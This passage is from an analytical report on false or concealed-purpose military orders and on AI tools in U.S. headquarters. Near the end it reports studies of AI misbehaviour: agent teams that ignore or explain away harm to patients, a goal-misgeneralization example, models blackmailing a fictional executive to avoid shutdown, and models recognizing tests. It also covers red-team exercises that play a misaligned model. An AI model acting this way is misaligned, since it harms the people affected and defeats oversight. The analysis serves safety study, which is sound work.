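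Even a perfect forecast of refusals would be of little use in predicting how soldiers would respond to false orders that look lawful. A soldier who would never torture a prisoner might guard a broadcasting building during an exercise without questioning the order. One of the 9% who would obey any order might still telephone his captain about an odd message to check that it was a real order.

*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) describes a similar gap in the rules for American officers. They know to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but they have no comparable rule for lawful actions that together damage the constitution. One officer will often see only part of the pattern. Shulkitas proposes that an officer with a credible concern put it in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints. The commander would still decide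 whether to go ahead.

This would suit an order with a concealed purpose quite well. The inspector general is outside the chain that delivered the order and could combine partial information from several officers. A false alarm would also do little damage, because the order still goes ahead. But letting the order go ahead is a serious drawback in a coup, where the plotters may need the building only until morning.

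### Questions that would connect the two

None of these surveys links the way soldiers are commanded to their willingness to query an order. Riley and colleagues relate mission command to trust, attitudes and unit outcomes. Carpenter and Santoso describe what troops would do with illegal orders, but not what kind of commanders those troops had. A survey could make the connection by adding a few questions to the ones CASAL already has about freedom and trust:

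1. In the past six months, have you received an order that seemed odd or out of place? What did you do first?
2. If you asked someone to confirm or explain it, whom did you ask, and how did your superior react?
3. When you last received an important order, did you already know what your superior's own commander wanted to achieve?
4. You receive this order by radio. What would you do in the next ten minutes?

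The first two questions are about past events, so soldiers can't overrate their courage as easily as they can in a hypothetical case, though they may misremember. The fourth would need several versions, all describing orders that look lawful, some with a stated purpose and some without. A few of the orders would be surprising but genuine. The answer choices should include asking the sender, asking someone else, waiting, carrying out the order and refusing it.

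The researchers could avoid having one person supply every rating by asking half of each unit about its command style and the other half about their willingness to query orders. If 50% of soldiers in tightly controlled units would query a strange order and 60% in freer units would, about 390 soldiers from each kind of unit would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Members of the same unit tend to answer alike, so the number needed would be higher, but a survey with 20,000 respondents could easily include enough soldiers.

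The researchers could give a soldier a short written situation and four orders, one of which contradicts the situation, and ask her to sketch a plan for carrying them all out. They could then record whether she mentions the contradiction unprompted, which would measure her alertness better than asking her how alert she is.

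## Wargames and working systems: AI in the headquarters

People wrote nearly all the orders in the cases, experiments and surveys above. Software now helps write genuine orders in at least part of the U.S. military, so an officer can learn less about an order from its wording. The observational evidence on AI comes from news reports, a few exercises and one large experiment with teams of AI agents. Much of the other literature consists of forecasts.

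### Tools in use

The best-known AI platform in American headquarters is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) say that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. They also say that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Maven has mostly relied on computer vision, which recognizes objects in images, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that it recently added large language models.

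The wider workforce uses GenAI.mil, a hub for language models that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok, and that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the hub. Later that month, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. The hub is for unclassified material (DefenseScoop, 2026), so secret plans should not pass through it. In May the Pentagon also made agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, though it was unclear when the models would be available there (Obis, 2026).

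These figures don't show how many people draft orders with AI. The clearest account of the practice comes from Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), he says his brigade trained language models on military doctrine and gave each staff section its own bots. During an exercise in April, the brigade could go from receiving a division order to sending its battalions a warning order in under half an hour. A warning order tells units to start preparing for an operation.

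Bell's staff used AI to process reports but not to devise the plan, because Bell thinks language models don't understand three-dimensional space. The AI processed more than 25,000 reports, mostly from drones, in ten days. That is one every 35 seconds, day and night, so people probably never read most of them. A planted report would have reached Bell's officers, if at all, as part of a summary.

AI had a larger role in an exercise at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College, where it played an entire headquarters. Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes it in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of a division, and the AI supplied what the corps above them normally would. A single medical service officer with little experience of targeting ran the AI. The corps's intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely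 exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 with AI and included updates to the commander's intent.

Weist presents this as a success but doesn't report how many errors there were or how often students challenged what they received. He warns that staff officers under time pressure may accept such material uncritically. The students also knew that the corps was imaginary, so they had no reason to ask whether its commander really meant what they received.

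### Two games at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, an AI planning tool from Scale AI. Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific. The organizers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan but later allowed it, still in an early phase of the game. The team immediately asked for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, but one still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the first recommendation anchored the team's thinking, delayed its corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

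Noticing the problem wasn't enough here, just as it wasn't for the West Point cadets who found the colonel's email odd and clicked anyway. The remark also suggests that people can give software the kind of authority they give to rank. But it was one remark by one player, and officers get attached to a colonel's first draft too. To show that AI makes this worse, researchers would have to give some teams the same flawed plan from a human planner.

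In the other game, on 1 July, new Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they were not simply copying it. But neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan. The lead facilitator, who had noticed the same omission in earlier classes, pointed this out.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is by its nature unable to reason about situations without precedent, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One omission can't establish this inability, particularly as the students made the same omission and nothing in the scenario mentioned Taiwan. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since. It is safer to conclude only that the group and its AI were working from the same material, and that someone with other experience corrected them.

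Their advice would help against false orders even if they are wrong about what AI can do. They want planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI, and to stop using the tool when they no longer understand the plan. A person should brief the plan and answer for it. An officer who has already worked out roughly what the situation requires can compare a strange draft with that assessment.

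### When intent and detail are cheap

Field Marshal Slim wrote the statement of his intention himself and left the rest of each order to his staff. AI can now write both parts. At the staff college, one non-specialist used it to produce a corps commander's intent and many pages of supporting detail. Neither a sensible purpose nor the correct format is therefore good evidence that a human commander intended the order.

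Some invented numbers show how much a subordinate might lose. Suppose, as before, that one order in 10,000 is false, and that 95% of genuine orders look right in both format and purpose. If only 10% of false orders look right, an order that looks wrong deserves far more attention than one that looks right. If AI helps forgers raise that share to 95%, false orders look right as often as genuine ones, and the officer can't use appearance to tell them apart.

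| Chance that the order is false | Forgers usually make mistakes | Forgers write as well as the staff |
|---|---|---|
| It looks right | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Something looks wrong | 1 in 560 | 1 in 10,000 |

AI weakens an advantage that each philosophy has against false orders. Software that has seen a battalion's earlier orders can fill in a long detailed order without slips, and it can help a forger invent a purpose that makes sense to people who know the operation.

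A purpose the lieutenant heard in person on an earlier day keeps its value, as does anything she can see for herself. An intent the commander wrote and delivered face to face, as the U.S. Army prefers, is now one of the few signs that a person has thought about the order. A commander who asks the staff's AI to write up "my intent as usual" and signs the result removes that sign without anyone noticing.

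A long document can also hide an order with a concealed purpose. If the summaries grow from three pages to 20, the commander has to read all 20 or trust the staff to have read them, and the staff may in turn be trusting the software.

AI's ability to process text quickly also helps defenders. An AI could compare every incoming order with the training calendar, transport bookings and the orders of neighbouring battalions, which no clerk has time to do. It might well notice that nobody had booked umpires for the supposed exercise at the broadcasting building. But the check is not independent if the same AI drafted the order, or if the checking AI relies on the same falsified calendar.

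### Does everyone see the same picture?

Officers can catch one another's mistakes only if they know different things. AI could reduce those differences by giving every headquarters a summary of the same data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. Using those systems together was probably tedious, but when two of them disagreed, users had a reason to find out why.

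The best defence of AI summaries is in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, by Sorin Matei, a communication professor, and Kyle Reed, an Army intelligence officer. They argue that under mission command, people at different levels should have different information, with plentiful detail flowing up from the field and short guidance based on the commander's intent flowing down. They want AI first to organize drone footage, reports and other raw material into linked databases ("condensation"), then to extract what each commander needs ("distillation"). A battalion commander might get one message reporting that the main supply route is out of action and giving the alternative, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges.

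Matei and Reed cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. This is a serious argument, and it also applies to false orders, because an officer with 40 unread updates is unlikely to notice that another one contradicts her instructions. By this account, a platoon leader and a general would also see different information, which seems to answer the worry about a single picture.

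This is only a partial answer. Under this scheme, the platoon leader and the general see different extracts from the same databases. If a false report of an enemy crossing gets into the databases, it can appear in both extracts in different words, and each will seem to confirm the other. Ten officers with ten such summaries are closer to the case of ten officers relying on one source, which was no better than having one officer.

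Filtering by relevance can also hide evidence of a concealed purpose, because such evidence would seldom bear on a question that the commander had thought to ask. In one system that Matei and Reed describe, the commander and staff choose three to five critical questions, and the software raises an alert when incoming data bears on one of them. A headquarters concerned about enemy artillery and river crossings would get no alert about missing umpires. People review the alerts and adjust the settings, but their review would not show them what the alerts had missed.

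They also propose measuring users' trust by how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations. By that measure, a commander with good reason to trust the system can score the same as one who adopts its recommendations without reading them. An army could learn more by inserting a few wrong recommendations in training and counting how many wrong and how many good ones commanders reject.

Matei and Reed's framework is a proposal that has not yet been put into practice in the form they describe, and the Ukrainian intelligence officer who requests a strike at the start of their article is fictional. The framework would be safer if subordinates could read the raw reports behind a summary, and if at least some of their information came from their own observation or from a neighbouring unit that used a different system.

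Using several AI models would help somewhat. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI and national security, warns that a flaw in a dominant model or family of models could become a single point of failure. It recommends that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, though each officer may still use only one. Two good models given the same false report may also both treat it as true.

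### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Armies have argued for decades about whether better communications make commanders delegate more or interfere more. AI gives both sides new arguments, but so far there is little evidence to settle the question.

A general who can watch every platoon on a screen may be tempted to direct them, which supports the view that control will move upward. Even Matei and Reed concede that this could turn into micromanagement. Wilcox and Metcalf think speed encourages both automation and centralization, though in their view hundreds of years of experience favour trusting subordinates. If they are right, junior officers will get less practice in judging orders.

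Central control does help against forgery, though, because a brigade commander who can see the company leaving the bridge will know within minutes that something is wrong. Like hourly radio calls, it helps much less against a concealed purpose, because the commander and the captain would both see the same false explanation for the move on screen.

However, AI could give a platoon leader analysis that once required a large staff. Daniels (2026) also argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* that American forces should presume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or nonexistent. If so, a general can't supervise every platoon, and subordinates will have to work from their commander's intent.

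But poor connections prevent queries as well as interference. The captain who can't reach her brigade can't ask it to confirm an order, and a neighbouring unit can't warn her. She may only be able to consult an AI on her own equipment, whose data stopped updating when the link failed. Her best protection would then be a purpose she already knew and a rule, agreed in advance, about which orders she must not carry out without confirmation.

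Faster planning can give subordinates more time. According to Breaking Defense, Bell's battalions had their defence planned 72 hours ahead of time, whereas orders normally come out around the time the enemy's scouts arrive. They used the extra time to rehearse and to improve their obstacles. A rehearsal brings together officers who know different parts of the plan, so it is also a good time to ask what the plan is for.

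In that exercise, the higher headquarters worked faster and left the time it saved to the units below it. In targeting, commanders are more likely to use the time saved for more targets. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of about one every four minutes, though many teams work at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone had to check a target. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool meant to be faster still. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep the judgment of the tool's users sharp, and quoted a former senior official who thought the urgency of deployment might explain why.

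Matei and Reed cite a student simulation at West Point in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The 3.3 minutes saved would cover most of a five-minute call to confirm a doubtful instruction, but an army that measures only speed would see the call as a setback.

Matei and Reed want armies to record the time of each step from observation to action, to find delays. The same records could show which rank made each decision and whether anyone questioned it. More useful than another prediction would be for an army to compare these records from before and after it introduced a system like Maven, to find out whether control had moved up or down the chain of command.

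### Subordinates made of software

Some military researchers want AI to take orders as well as give advice, and they often describe this in the language of mission command. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research system that helps develop courses of action. Its makers regard communicating intent clearly to machines, across a scattered team of soldiers and systems, as a major scientific hurdle. One of their methods lets leaders direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map.

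The U.S. Defense Department is also considering a new command for this kind of warfare. Planning was still under way in December, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

American policy on whom such systems should obey comes from a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The update is to ensure the adoption of AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also contains these definitions:

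- The chain of command is the properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct them as needed.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

A system that met this standard should reject an impostor's instructions, provided it could reliably identify who was giving them. The memorandum would also make tampering harder by requiring the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can materially change an AI system without federal knowledge and approval.

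It offers much less against an order with a concealed purpose. Steerability makes the system pursue whatever objectives it is given, and the memorandum does not require a machine to query an order that makes no sense. The reference to a "lawful objective" might help, but somebody has to judge whether an objective is lawful. In Seoul, colonels held up the real president's orders by asking questions and stalling. A drone built to follow the chain of command might have taken off at once. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. In a coup, the problem would lie within that chain of command.

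A drone that refused orders it considered improper might be more dangerous than one that obeyed, because it could misjudge the law or an enemy could learn how to make it refuse. This is a good reason to keep machines from overruling people, but it doesn't count against a machine that pauses to ask a second authorized person when there is time.

### Teams of agents and nobody's job

Software subordinates would often work in teams, and experiments now provide evidence on how such teams handle a problem that no member has been told to look for. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that across 12 business tasks, teams of agents achieved their commercial goals better than single agents but behaved less safely or ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why.

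In their main tests, an agent acting as project manager divided a programming job among eight others, which could not message one another. This looks much like detailed command. One job was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not achieve both goals, so the researchers could see which one they favoured. The other job was to recommend news articles that were popular but not misinformation, and these goals were also incompatible.

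Srinivasan and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that used the same model, and ran most combinations about 30 times. The table gives the difference in safety score, in percentage points. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases the program caught.

| Anthropic model | Sepsis: team compared with one agent | News: team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
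| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An army therefore couldn't predict how a team of agents would behave by testing a single agent or by testing the team on a different task.

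The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they discovered the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis job, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked much less well for the news job.

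The agents knew about the safety goal but had no reason to treat it as their own job, and each mostly kept to its assigned part. This is awkward for mission command because it suggests that telling subordinates the purpose may not be enough to make them check whether the whole operation serves it.

Several obvious remedies did little to close the gap, and none did so reliably. The researchers had the agents review each other's work, told them all that they were personally responsible for safety, or told them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some of the stronger models on the sepsis job. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a document defining a safe result.

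In a separate set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. The researchers added an ethics lead who sat outside the normal line of delegation and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap between teams and single agents, this change alone raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent. The ethics lead resembles the inspector general who would receive officers' concerns about lawful but harmful orders, but could also intervene.

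The results may not carry over to false orders. All the agents were Claude models, none of them was trying to deceive the others, and none of the tasks was military. People might behave differently, although psychologists have long found that bystanders are slower to help when they are in a group. A safety lead is also an attractive target. If somebody tampers with that agent, or if it runs on the same flawed model as the others, the team can't rely on its main safeguard.

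### A drafting tool with the wrong aim

In the previous examples, an AI could do harm because it was mistaken or because someone had misused it. CNAS is concerned with misalignment, in which a system has learned to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Its paper gives the example of an agent trained on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

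A misaligned system differs from a merely unreliable one in several ways that matter to a headquarters. It can do well in tests as long as its own aim and the intended one lead to the same behaviour. Greater ability may make the problem worse, because the system pursues the wrong aim more effectively. Its errors also tend to push in the same direction, while an unreliable system's errors may partly cancel out. A staff officer who found one strange movement in an order would correct it as a slip and miss that ten other small movements served the same end.

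If such a system drafted a brigade's orders, they would have a concealed purpose with no human plotter behind it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from another think tank, IAPS, says that misalignment, tampering or bad data can affect decisions to use force even when a human is formally in control.

CNAS gives three reasons why misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations unlike those in training, and enemies try to create them. Models may have learned from the many stories in which military AI turns on its operators. Developers train models to be honest and harmless, but armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive enemies and help use force, and to do so only in the right circumstances.

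These are reasons to expect a problem, but the paper describes no case of a misaligned AI influencing a military order. Its evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests of commercial models, including one in which leading models often blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. CNAS acknowledges that critics found such scenarios unrealistic and that models have behaved less badly in actual use. There has been little research on whether a military setting makes any difference.

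Testing can't fully settle the question, because models increasingly recognize tests. In some alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing the test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which the paper quotes, the Pentagon nevertheless accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

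Mission command gives some protection, as it does against a human plotter, because the drafting tool writes less and the commander has less to read. But a force loses much of that protection if the subordinates who work out the details all plan with the same model.

CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the opponent, acts as a misaligned model with the access a real one would have, to test whether the organization's safeguards would detect and contain it. The staff college has already had an AI play a corps headquarters for two weeks. Its instructors could have written one corps order that served the wrong purpose and a few that were surprising but sound, then counted how many of the 61 students asked about each. One staff of 61 students is too small to compare mission command with detailed command, but the college repeats its exercises with new classes and could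 run some under each.
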